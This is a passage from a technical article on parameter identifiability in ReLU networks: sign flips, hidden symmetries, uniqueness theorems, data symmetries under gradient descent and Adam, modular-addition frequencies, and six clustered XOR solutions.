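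The restriction to a bounded set matters for twins that face opposite ways. Stock and Gribonval show that |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is the only way to build the absolute value from two neurons if we know the function on the whole line. On a bounded interval there are other ways. For example, 2 max(0, x) − max(0, x + 5) + 5 equals |x| for every x ≥ −5, but at x = −6 it gives 5 instead of 6. Replacing both 5s with a larger number moves the second kink further left and extends the agreement as far as we like.

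Stock and Gribonval also prove a local result that doesn't need the second condition. If a layer has no twins and every neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, then rescaling is the only small change to the weights that preserves f. For a network with d input dimensions and n neurons, (d + 1)(n + 1) input points are enough to detect any other small change, which is eight points for the three-neuron example. Thus no continuous path of equivalent weights connects such a network to its flipped version unless the path adds or duplicates neurons.

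Ramakrishnan proves uniqueness under the stronger condition that no sum of the products aᵢwᵢ is zero, even when some of them are subtracted. The network max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) violates this condition because its two products are both 1, and 1 − 1 = 0. Stock and Gribonval's theorem shows that it is still unique. The difference matters little in practice, since almost all weights satisfy both conditions.

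Ramakrishnan's classification goes further because it also covers the exceptions. To compare two single-output networks, we first clean them up:

1. Remove neurons with an outgoing weight of zero.
2. Move neurons that output a constant into the output bias.
3. Merge neurons that share a hyperplane and face the same way.
4. Rescale until every outgoing weight is 1 or −1.

For instance, two neurons without biases, with incoming weights (4, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 1) and outgoing weights 2 and 3, merge into one neuron with incoming weights (11, 11, 11) and outgoing weight 1. We then subtract one cleaned network from the other and clean up the difference. The two networks compute the same function exactly when no neurons remain and the output biases agree, or when the remaining neurons form pairs max(0, z) − max(0, −z) whose linear functions sum to zero when added to the difference in output biases.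 For networks with several outputs, we apply the test to each output separately. The paper includes a program for the clean-up step.

### What surplus neurons add

These uniqueness conditions exclude most of what happens when a layer has more neurons than its function has kinks. Theiss and colleagues sort the resulting redundancy into groups of duplicates, which share one neuron's job, groups that cancel to zero, and groups that together produce a linear function. We have already met duplicates and canceling groups. An example from Stock and Gribonval shows how misleading a linear group can be:

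x = max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x) + t

This holds for every t. Someone who inspected the two neurons would find a sharp threshold at t, with one neuron for each side, even though the function is a straight line.

Even one surplus neuron can loosen the constraints on the rest. The three-neuron example also has this four-neuron version:

f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 4 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x − 3) + 2

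At x = −2, 0, 2 and 4 it gives the correct values 5, 4, 1 and −4. The neurons with kinks at −1 and 3 now both face right, which no three-neuron version allows. Of the two neurons at x = 1, the one that faces left has a positive outgoing weight even though f bends downward there. The sign of a neuron's outgoing weight always matches the direction of the bend when the neuron has no twin, but for twins f fixes only the sum of their outgoing weights, here −4 + 1 = −3.

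One spare neuron is enough here because there is only one input. With more inputs, adding a twin changes the slope only in the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane it shares. Flipping a neuron with a different hyperplane may require a correction in another direction, and so more spare neurons.

Some structure is present in every network that computes f, however many surplus neurons the network has. Theiss and colleagues call a hyperplane's class essential if its total jump isn't zero, and every network that computes f needs at least one neuron in each essential class. They prove that every change in their catalog adds, duplicates or scales a layer's responses, or undoes one of these operations. For a ReLU network, f therefore determines which hyperplanes must be present. A given neuron's hyperplane needn't be one of them, since the neuron may belong to a canceling group.

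### Bent hyperplanes in deeper networks

With a second hidden layer, a neuron's boundary can bend. Let the first layer compute h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and let the output be

f(x) = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1)

Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the outer neuron switches on at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, h₁ is zero and the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Where x₂ is negative, the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1. The three pieces join at (0, 1) and (1, 0) to form a boundary called a bent hyperplane.

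The kinks of the first layer show in f only where the outer neuron is active. The line x₁ = 0 is therefore visible above (0, 1) and invisible below it. Even so, we can recover a lot from the point where the boundaries meet:

- **Order of the layers.** The outer neuron's boundary bends at x₁ = 0, but the line x₁ = 0 doesn't bend at the outer neuron's boundary. So x₁ = 0 belongs to the earlier layer.
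- **Weights.** The gradient of the outer neuron's input is (0, 1) to the left of x₁ = 0 and (1, 1) to the right. The difference, (1, 0), is the weight between the two neurons times the incoming weights of h₁.
- **Orientation.** For x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 1, f equals x₂ − 1 and doesn't depend on x₁. The only other first-layer neuron responds to x₂ alone, so the neuron on x₁ = 0 must be silent there.

A neuron's jump can now differ between the flat pieces of its boundary. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives the jump on each piece as the length of the gradient of the neuron's input there, times the combined weight of all active paths from the neuron to the output. In the example, the jump is √2 on the slanted piece and 1 on the other two. If every neuron in some later layer outputs zero along a piece, no active path reaches the output and the piece disappears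 from f.

Phuong and Lampert use this geometry to prove their uniqueness theorem. The folds of f aren't labeled by layer, and a neuron in the last layer can produce a fold that looks like a first-layer hyperplane. They narrow down which layer a fold came from by tracing where other folds bend. If a second fold bends at the first, a third bends at the second, and so on for m steps, then the first fold comes from at least m layers before the last hidden one. They construct a network in which each first-layer hyperplane starts a chain long enough to rule out every later layer. They also keep at least one neuron active in every layer at every input, so that no fold disappears. The first-layer hyperplanes are enough to recover that layer's weights, and the argument then repeats with the first layer removed.

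The theorem covers single-output networks whose layers never widen and whose hidden layers have at least two neurons each. For each such architecture, some network exists whose weights are unique, up to the trivial symmetries, among "general" networks of the same architecture. Almost all networks are general, and the definition excludes degenerate cases such as neurons that exactly cancel. The abstract claims more strongly that reordering and scaling are the only transformations that preserve the function. This is true of transformations that preserve the function of every network of the architecture, but particular networks can have more.

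In the same year, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used similar geometry to build a reconstruction algorithm. It evaluates an unknown network at chosen inputs and deduces its architecture and weights, up to reordering and rescaling. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) restates the conditions the algorithm needs. The bent hyperplanes must intersect in general position, and each linear piece of f must correspond to a single pattern of active and silent neurons, at least near the intersections. Every neuron's boundary must also cross the boundary of every neuron in the next layer, because the algorithm measures the weight between two neurons from the bend where their boundaries cross. Stock and Gribonval add that Rolnick and Kording don't describe the measure-zero set on which the algorithm may fail, and that they count the required samples only for the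 first layer.

Ramakrishnan's flippable network contradicts this restated lemma. With only one hidden layer, there are no later boundaries that could bend, so the crossings don't determine orientation, and we have to find it from the remainder. For one hidden layer, we can repair the lemma by also excluding flippable sets, which removes only a measure-zero set of weights.

### Hidden symmetries

Grigsby and colleagues call a parameter change a hidden symmetry if it preserves the function and isn't a combination of reordering and rescaling. They describe four ways hidden symmetries arise in deep networks.

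Neurons after the first hidden layer receive only non-negative inputs. If such a neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative, it outputs zero for every input, and small changes to those weights don't affect the network's function.

**Neurons in consecutive layers that are never active together.** The function

max(0, max(0, −x) − w max(0, x) − 1)

is the same for every w ≥ 0. The outer neuron is active only for x < −1, where max(0, x) is zero, so the weight w never has any effect.

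**A later neuron that erases an earlier kink.** The previous section used the function max(0, max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₁) − 1), in which the kink of max(0, x₂) never shows. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* proves that we can slide such a kink. The function

max(0, max(0, x₂ + t) − max(0, x₁) − 1 − t)

is the same for every t ≥ −1. The hidden kink lies at x₂ = −t, so it can be anywhere from x₂ = 1 downward.

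**Signals that fill only part of the space available to them.** Let h₁ = max(0, x + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x + 2). Whenever x > −1, h₂ is exactly h₁ + 1, so the next layer can trade one for the other. The neuron

max(0, (1 − t)h₁ + t h₂ − 1 − t)

computes max(0, x) for every t ≥ −1. At t = 0 it reads only h₁, and at t = 1 it reads only h₂. Tracing which earlier neuron "causes" this one to fire would give opposite answers for two equivalent networks.

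To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues measured the functional dimension of random networks, which is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. Each hidden neuron has one rescaling that leaves the function unchanged, so the maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A lower value means the weights can also change continuously in other ways without altering the function. The researchers sampled 5,000 networks for each architecture, with one output and as many inputs as neurons per hidden layer. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum.

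| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Depth makes hidden symmetries more common. Width reduces them only if the number of inputs grows too. When Grigsby and colleagues fixed the inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks without hidden symmetries fell slightly. They think this is because the boundaries of neighboring neurons are more likely to cross when there are more input dimensions.

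It is less clear which mechanism is mainly responsible. In the architectures where many networks reached the maximum, the remaining networks tended to fall short by multiples of the width. A permanently silent neuron should cause a shortfall of twice the width, and a pair that is never active together should cause a shortfall of one, so neither explains the pattern well. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that one of the other two mechanisms may be responsible but leave the question open.

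The percentages could overestimate or underestimate how many networks are unique. Measuring at a finite number of inputs can only underestimate the functional dimension, so the true shares of networks at the maximum may be higher. But an isolated alternative such as a flip doesn't lower the dimension, so a network at the maximum can still not be unique. The networks were also untrained, and the paper leaves the effect of training for future work.

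### What "most" and "generic" mean

Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has an open set of identifiable parameters. The word "most" in their title refers to architectures. Earlier, Phuong and Lampert had covered networks whose layers never widen, and Grigsby and colleagues those whose layers are never narrower than the input. Neither result covered, for example, a network that first widens beyond its input and later narrows below it.

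Grillo and Montúfar also prove a stronger form of uniqueness. Phuong and Lampert's theorem compares a network only with general networks, so a degenerate network with different weights might still compute the same function. The new theorem rules out all other parameters of the same architecture. It follows that all these architectures can attain the maximum functional dimension. A network with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 10 neurons and one output has 341 parameters and 30 hidden neurons, so its maximum is 341 − 30 = 311.

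An open set has positive volume but can still be a small part of the whole, so the theorem doesn't imply that a typical network is identifiable. Grigsby and colleagues' networks with five hidden layers all have architectures that the theorem covers, but at most 5% of them reached the maximum dimension in the measurements.

Almost all parameters are generic, but generic parameters aren't always identifiable. In Grillo and Montúfar's definition, a network is generic if its hyperplanes cross in general position and the products of weight matrices along active neurons have the largest possible rank. This excludes coincidences that a small change to the weights would remove, but it allows a permanently silent neuron, because a neuron with only negative weights still has only negative weights after a small change. With one hidden layer, the distinction hardly matters because almost all weights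 are both generic and identifiable, but in deeper networks the non-identifiable parameters have positive volume.

Requiring a network to have no superfluous neurons does not help either. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of networks whose weights can vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network computes that function.

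For two hidden layers, the share of identifiable networks can be worked out exactly if the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, which counts the output as a layer, shows that a generic network of this kind fails to be identifiable in exactly three cases:

- some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never active
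- some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active and acts linearly
- all second-layer neurons have a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, with every other incoming weight and the bias negative, so they hide that neuron's kink

These conditions depend only on signs. Suppose both layers have five neurons and each sign is positive or negative with equal probability. A second-layer neuron has five weights and a bias, so all six signs agree with probability 1/32. The probability that this happens in none of the five neurons is (31/32)⁵, or about 85%, and the third case is too rare to change that figure. At width 10 the probability is about 99%. Random networks with two hidden layers are therefore usually identifiable, and hidden symmetries are typical only in deeper networks or those with very narrow layers.

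Applying this check to each pair of adjacent layers doesn't establish that a deeper network is identifiable. The same paper proves that some networks with three hidden layers are not identifiable as a whole, even though the first and second layers together are, and so are the second and third. The second and third layers are identifiable when they can receive every possible input, but inside the network they receive only what the first layer can produce, which may be too little to determine their weights.

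Theorems about almost all parameters also may not apply to a particular trained network, because some targets, such as the flat-sided bump, require exact cancellations. For a single network, a checkable condition like that of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues is more useful.

### Equivalence across layers

The function doesn't always determine the number of layers. For example,

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

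Both sides clip x to the interval [0, 1], but the left side uses two hidden layers and the right side uses one. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, point out that changes within a single layer cannot turn one into the other. Such changes account for every equivalence between tanh networks, but ReLU networks need rules that act across layers.

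They take these rules from Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. Its basic operations are

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

The "and" operation is a ReLU neuron with two incoming weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Zhang and Bölcskei translate a network into a formula, layer by layer, and then rely on a theorem by the logician C. C. Chang, who proved that if two formulas have the same value for all inputs, a finite number of steps turns one into the other, each applying one of a fixed list of axioms. Two networks therefore compute the same function exactly when applying the axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's.

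One of the axioms contains the sign identity. It says that "(x and not y) or y" equals "(y and not x) or x". Written with ReLU, this is

max(0, x − y) + y = max(0, y − x) + x

and both sides are the larger of x and y. Moving the terms around gives max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z with z = x − y. Other axioms reorder neurons or regroup operations across several layers.

The axioms can also simplify a network. Zhang and Bölcskei consider a network that computes "x and y" on one branch and combines "y and not x" with "x and not y" on another. The second branch first computes max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y), which are never both positive, so it always outputs zero. The axioms reduce the network's formula to "x and y", which leaves the single neuron max(0, x + y − 1).

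The result covers networks with one output on a bounded box of inputs, and it excludes certain degenerate networks. The basic axioms are enough for integer weights, while rational and real weights require additional axioms that account for scaling. The intermediate formulas in a derivation needn't correspond to networks, so deriving one network from another may not give a sequence of networks between them.

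## Symmetries of the data and the target

Flips, rescaling and the other changes described so far preserve the network's function, but networks that compute different functions can also have the same average error on the data. For example, the six XOR solutions that Theiss and colleagues trained form two families that compute different functions, so no flip or rescaling can turn a member of one family into a member of the other. If the data have a symmetry, we can use it to construct such networks in a general way.

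### Transforming the weights instead of the data

Let W be the matrix whose rows are the incoming weight vectors of the first layer, and let f_W be the network's function, with all other weights held fixed. Let g be an invertible linear transformation of the inputs, such as a rotation. The first layer uses the input only through Wx, and (Wg)x = W(gx), so

f_{Wg}(x) = f_W(gx)

The loss L(W) is the average of ℓ(f_W(x), y) over the data, where y is the target and ℓ measures the error. Suppose that the pair (gx, y) has the same joint distribution as (x, y). Then

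L(Wg) = E[ℓ(f_W(gx), y)] = E[ℓ(f_W(x), y)] = L(W)

The middle step uses the symmetry, because averaging over the transformed data gives the same result as averaging over the original data. The argument holds for any activation function, any number of layers and any ℓ.

The network with weights Wg is a symmetric copy of the original. For example, the quarter turn g(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, x₁) changes the neuron max(0, x₁ − 1) into max(0, −x₂ − 1), so a threshold on the first input becomes a threshold on the second. Zhao and colleagues point out that the invertible weight changes that preserve the loss form a group, so combining or undoing them also preserves the loss. Four quarter turns, for instance, restore the original network.

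A finite training set is symmetric under g when g maps the set of labeled examples onto itself. Real data are rarely exactly symmetric, but adding a mirror-reversed copy of every training photo, with the same label, makes the set symmetric under reflection.

Some symmetries also change the labels. Suppose that (gx, hy) has the same distribution as (x, y), where h permutes the classes or negates the target, and that applying h to both prediction and target leaves the error unchanged. The symmetric copy is then h⁻¹f(gx), and its loss is

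E[ℓ(h⁻¹f(gx), y)] = E[ℓ(f(gx), hy)] = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

We build the transformed network by replacing W with Wg and applying h⁻¹ to the output weights and output bias. If the target is an odd function such as x³, and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, we negate the incoming weights, outgoing weights and output bias but keep the hidden biases unchanged. For example, the neuron 2 max(0, x − 0.3) becomes −2 max(0, −x − 0.3), which has its kink at −0.3 and is active to the left of it. XOR has both kinds of symmetry, since exchanging its inputs preserves the label and flipping one input reverses it.

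### When training treats the copies alike

Equal loss doesn't guarantee that training finds each copy equally often. That also requires an initialization and an optimizer that respect the symmetry.

Gradient descent respects rotations and reflections. Differentiating L(Wg) = L(W) gives ∇L(Wg)gᵀ = ∇L(W). A rotation or reflection satisfies gᵀ = g⁻¹, so ∇L(Wg) = ∇L(W)g. One step with learning rate η from the transformed weights then gives

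Wg − η∇L(Wg) = (W − η∇L(W))g

which is the transformed version of the step from W. The same holds at every later step, so a run that starts at Wg ends at the symmetric copy of the run that starts at W. If the initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, W and Wg are equally likely starting points, and the two outcomes are therefore equally likely too. Weight decay doesn't change this, because rotations preserve the sum of squared weights. Random batches don't either, provided that a batch and its transformed version are equally likely.

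When a symmetry g stretches some directions and shrinks others, the two copies it relates still have equal loss, but gᵀ does not equal g⁻¹. Gradient descent runs started from these copies can therefore stop being related by g.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, preserves even fewer symmetries. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, η. Suppose a neuron's two incoming weights have the gradient (3, 4). Adam's first step is then −η(1, 1). If we rotate the problem so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step is −η(1, 0), but rotating the original step gives −η(1.4, −0.2). Reordering the coordinates or changing their signs causes no such mismatch, because Adam uses the same rule for every coordinate and its scaling doesn't depend on the gradient's sign.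 Initial weights drawn uniformly from an interval around zero, a common default, also have a distribution that is symmetric only under reordering and sign changes.

With Adam and rotation-symmetric data, all rotated copies of a solution have the same loss, but training can produce some rotations more often than others. If trained neurons line up with the input axes, the alignment might therefore come from the optimizer rather than the data.

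### Exact fits don't produce new kinks

Suppose a network f equals a target t at every input, and t has a symmetry g, so that t(gx) = t(x). The network's symmetric copy computes f(gx) = t(gx) = t(x) = f(x), the same function. A function determines its own kinks, so for a one-layer network g must map the set of kink hyperplanes in f onto itself. Individual neurons may swap hyperplanes or change orientation, and spare neurons that cancel each other may move, but the copy's output has no new kinks.

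For example, the triangular bump from the section on sign flips is symmetric under x → −x. Its symmetric copy is the mirror version already described, and both have kinks at −1, 0 and 1.

A symmetry can therefore produce a new set of kinks only if the fit is approximate, or exact only on the data. For a small example of the latter, take three data points at x = −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1. The network

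2 max(0, −x − 0.5) + max(0, x)

fits all three exactly, and so does its copy, 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, −x). The first has kinks at −0.5 and 0, and the second has kinks at 0 and 0.5. At x = 0.5, where there is no data, the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.

A finite ReLU network usually can't exactly match a target with a continuous symmetry, such as rotation, at every input. A network of any depth is linear (plus a constant) on each of finitely many regions. In a region where its gradient isn't zero, the sets of points with equal output are flat. A rotation-symmetric function is constant on each sphere around the origin, and spheres are curved. So a rotation-symmetric network must have zero gradient on every region, and since it is continuous, it must be constant. A network trained on a non-constant rotation-symmetric target can therefore only approximate it.

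### Four neurons that estimate distance

Take two inputs with a rotation-symmetric distribution, and let the target be r, the distance from the origin. The four neurons max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), each with outgoing weight c, compute

f(x) = c(|x₁| + |x₂|)

At an angle θ from the first axis, this equals c·r·s(θ), where s(θ) = |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Over all angles, the average of s is 4/π ≈ 1.273 and the average of s² is 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.637. The best c is the ratio of these, about 0.778. The mean squared error, divided by the mean of r², is then

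1 − (4/π)² / (1 + 2/π) ≈ 0.0095

or about 0.95%. The distribution of r drops out because the angle is independent of it.

Rotating all four weight vectors by the same angle gives another network with exactly this error. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the neurons respond to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂. The table gives both networks' outputs at a distance of 1, where the target is 1.

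| Angle of the input | Neurons along the axes | Neurons along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.778 | 1.100 |
| 15° | 0.953 | 1.063 |
| 30° | 1.063 | 0.953 |
| 45° | 1.100 | 0.778 |

Someone who inspected the first network might conclude that it handles the two coordinates separately. The second network is just as accurate but combines them. Every rotation between 0 and 90 degrees gives a different set of neurons, and a 90-degree rotation gives the original neurons in a different order.

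Three neurons pointing 120 degrees apart do better than four at right angles, with an error of only about 0.18%. Like the earlier trio with these directions, they form a flippable set. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives the same set of neurons as flipping them, so the function stays the same. Smaller rotations give different functions with the same error.

Adding neurons improves the fit, but the orientation remains just as arbitrary. Ten evenly spaced pairs, each a neuron and its mirror image, reduce the error to about 0.001%, and rotating all 20 neurons together doesn't increase it.

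### A student that singles out one input

Even when an exact and symmetric solution exists, gradient descent may stop at a less symmetric one. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Symmetry & Critical Points for a Model Shallow Neural Network*, analyze a student network trained to match the teacher

t(x) = max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x_k)

on normally distributed inputs. The student has k neurons, no biases and outgoing weights fixed at 1. Reordering the inputs preserves both the data and the teacher. Arjevani and Field prove that a student with zero loss must have the teacher's neurons in some order. This agrees with the exact-fit argument, since normally distributed inputs can occur anywhere and zero loss therefore means equality everywhere.

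But the loss also has spurious minima, where it is above zero but no small change lowers it. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir had found earlier that stochastic gradient descent often ends at such points for k between 6 and 20. Arjevani and Field describe several families. One, type A, is as symmetric as the teacher, so reordering the inputs only reorders its neurons. In another, type II, this holds only for reorderings that leave one input, x_k, in place. As k grows, k − 1 student neurons approach teacher neurons, while the last one approaches max(0, −x_k), the mirror image of the remaining teacher neuron, max(0, x_k).

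The sign identity suggests why this adds so little loss. The student has max(0, −x_k) instead of max(0, x_k), so it lacks the linear term x_k. The other neurons can supply it if each gives x_k a weight of about 2/k. About half of them are active on a typical input, so together they add roughly (k/2)(2/k)x_k = x_k. The number of active neurons varies across inputs, so the correction is imperfect, but it improves as k grows. Arjevani and Field show that the loss at the minima Safran and Shamir found shrinks like (½ − 2/π²)/k, or about 0.30/k.

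Any of the k inputs can be the one that differs from the rest. Type II has k²(k − 1)! symmetric copies, which is 4,320 for k = 6. Dividing by the 720 orderings of six neurons leaves six different sets of neurons. With a symmetric initialization, all six sets are equally likely, so we can't infer from the one backward-facing neuron in a trained student which input is most important in the teacher.

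### Modular addition

Researchers have studied the effects of symmetry most closely in modular addition, where a network receives two numbers x and y and must output the remainder of x + y after division by p. Each possible number usually has its own input, which is 1 when that number occurs and 0 otherwise, and each possible answer has its own output score, or logit.

If p is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero u modulo p preserves the task, because ux + uy = u(x + y). For example, with p = 7 and u = 3, the equation 2 + 6 = 1 becomes 6 + 4 = 3, which is also true modulo 7. This symmetry only reorders the inputs and outputs, so both gradient descent and Adam preserve it.

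In these networks, a trained neuron's incoming weight for the number x is close to a multiple of cos(2πkx/p + φ), where the frequency k is the number of cycles the wave completes as x runs from 0 to p, and φ is its phase. Replacing x by ux changes the frequency from k to uk. If p is prime, then for any two nonzero frequencies, some u turns one into the other, so no nonzero frequency is special. Frequencies k and p − k describe the same waves, which leaves (p − 1)/2 distinct nonzero frequencies, or 56 for p = 113.

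McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, use this symmetry to compare neurons. They reorder the numbers so that each neuron's frequency becomes 1. After this reordering, neurons from three architectures trained with p = 59 have the same shape, although they looked unrelated before.

A group of neurons with frequency k can together contribute cos(2πk(x + y − z)/p) to the score for answer z. This contribution is largest at the correct answer, but it is always nearly as large at some wrong answer. For p = 113 the gap is only 1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015, and it is the same for every k. Combining several frequencies widens the gap, because the wrong answers that score nearly as high differ from one frequency to another.

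In early work on this task, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers with p = 113 on 30% of the pairs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained similar models. Their runs ended up with these frequencies:

| Run | Nanda and colleagues | Chughtai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
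| 1 | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 40, 44, 53 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 11, 12, 18 |
| 5 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | |

Across all pairs of the nine runs, there are nine shared frequencies in total. Random sets of the same sizes would also share about nine, so these runs show no sign of a preferred frequency. Each network still depends on its own frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed the listed frequencies from the four additional runs, the loss became worse than chance, whereas removing all the others improved it.

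Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, in which networks share a family of algorithms but each network's features are somewhat arbitrary. Strong universality would require the same features in every network.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a small random set of frequencies can be enough in idealized networks that add equally weighted waves. For p = 113, with four random frequencies, the probability is at least one half that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than 10% of its own score. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. They also found that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number tend to learn all the frequencies, while adding layers or a trainable encoding of the numbers sharply reduces how many are learned.

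In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer network of the first sort on all pairs, with 512 ReLU neurons and p = 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. In a network this wide, the list of frequencies no longer differs between runs, but which neuron gets which frequency is still arbitrary.

The initial weights determine which frequency a neuron learns. They are random and contain every frequency at some strength. He and colleagues show that, when the weights start small, neurons barely affect one another early in training, and the frequencies within each neuron compete. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its output phase is closer to twice its input phase. Training also pulls the phases toward that relation, and the leading frequency eventually outgrows the rest.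 Multiplying the numbers by u before training would put a different frequency in the lead. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a squared activation function and training on all pairs, each neuron is equally likely to end up with any nonzero frequency and its phase is uniformly random.

The random phases connect this task to sign flips. Negating a neuron's incoming weights shifts its phase by half a cycle, which leaves twice the phase unchanged, so a neuron and its mirror image need the same outgoing weights. In the 512-neuron network, replacing ReLU with the absolute value after training left accuracy at 100%. He et al. explain that the neurons' linear parts cancel when the phases are evenly spread. The same cancellation allows the whole layer to be flipped, so the function doesn't determine these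 neurons' active sides either.

When runs keep different frequencies, or weight them differently, they compute different functions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, for p = 31 and a fixed set of training pairs, the logits of runs that differed only in their initial weights had a correlation of just 0.446. As a rough guide, two networks that each gave equal weight to a random seven of the 15 frequencies would have an expected correlation of 7/15, or about 0.47. The fixed training set complicates this comparison slightly, because a particular random selection of pairs isn't symmetric under multiplication. It could favor some frequencies by accident, although no frequency is favored on average over selections.

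Relations between frequencies can recur even though single frequencies don't. Chughtai and colleagues also trained four networks without attention for p = 113, which learned between 10 and 15 frequencies each. In their lists, I count 27 cases of a network learning both a frequency and its double, where random sets would give about 10. For example, one network learned 7, 22, 24, 25 and 36 early on and later added their doubles, 14, 44, 48, 50 and 41 (2 × 36 = 72, which is equivalent to 113 − 72 = 41). This is probably because applying ReLU to a wave creates a component at twice its frequency. Multiplication by u preserves the doubling, since it turns k and 2k into uk and 2uk.

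By the same symmetry argument, preferences for some frequencies over others can appear when the modulus isn't prime, because multiplication then can't turn every frequency into every other. With a modulus of 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, and reordering the numbers by multiplication can't turn it into a wave of frequency 1.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks to combine reorderings of five objects, a task in which irreducible representations play the role of frequencies. No symmetry of this task exchanges these representations, and the networks learned some more often than others. Across 50 runs, they usually learned a particular one-dimensional and a particular four-dimensional representation, and never the six-dimensional one.

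The encoding of the inputs can also break the symmetry. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies modular addition with p = 20, but represents each number by a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. The pattern contains waves of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learns them in that order. If each number had a separate input, multiplying the numbers by 3 would turn frequency 1 into frequency 3, and neither would have an advantage.

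## A worked example: two ReLU neurons that learn XOR

XOR is small enough that we can list each kind of solution that training finds, count how often each occurs and trace the differences between them to their causes. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU neurons, the fewest that can solve the task.

### The experiment

The data are the four points (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). A point's label is 1 if its coordinates have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. The network predicts label 1 if its output is positive and label 0 if it is negative. Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy, which is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for an output of size m with the correct sign. This loss shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero.

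Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, drawing every initial weight and bias uniformly from between −0.71 and 0.71. Each run took ten million steps of Adam on all four points, with a learning rate of 0.1. Only 296 runs converged, which they defined as reaching a final loss below 10⁻¹². A loss that low requires outputs of about 28 in magnitude.

Such a low success rate is normal for a network this small. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, reported that two ReLU neurons learned XOR in 28% of runs with Adam and 23% with gradient descent. With seven neurons, Adam succeeded in 97% of runs. Small networks fail partly because a ReLU neuron passes no gradient from inputs for which it outputs zero. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) proves that, in a similar small network, gradient descent ends at a local minimum with probability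 at least 0.75. With that probability, at least one data point starts without an active neuron that could push its output in the right direction, and it never gains one.

To sort the 296 converged networks, Theiss and colleagues described each neuron by its direction, the distance of its kink line from the origin and its rescaled outgoing weight. They compared two networks by matching their neurons in whichever order gave the closer fit. Reordering and positive scaling therefore can't make two networks look different. They then used a clustering algorithm to merge similar networks step by step, stopping at the largest jump in merging distance. This left six clusters, with 88, 83, 34, 34, 32 and 25 networks.

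### The six solutions

In all six solutions, the two incoming weight vectors lie along the same diagonal of the square. The network therefore uses only one combination of its inputs, either the difference D = x₂ − x₁ or the sum S = x₁ + x₂. At the data points, D is 0 when the signs match and ±2 when they differ, while S is 0 when the signs differ and ±2 when they match. Either way, the network has to separate 0 from ±2.

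The table gives the closed form of each solution, multiplied by √2 so that the outputs on the data are exactly 1 and −1. The trained networks have much larger outputs but nearly the same geometry. Of their 592 neurons, 19 had a kink line at a nonstandard distance from the origin and two pointed in a nonstandard direction.

| Solution | Family | Output | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagonal | 2 max(0, D) − max(0, D + 2) + 1 | 32 |
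| 2 | Diagonal | max(0, D) + max(0, −D) − 1 | 83 |
| 3 | Diagonal | 2 max(0, −D) − max(0, 2 − D) + 1 | 25 |
| 4 | Anti-diagonal | max(0, S + 2) − 2 max(0, S) − 1 | 34 |
| 5 | Anti-diagonal | −max(0, S) − max(0, −S) + 1 | 88 |
| 6 | Anti-diagonal | max(0, 2 − S) − 2 max(0, −S) − 1 | 34 |

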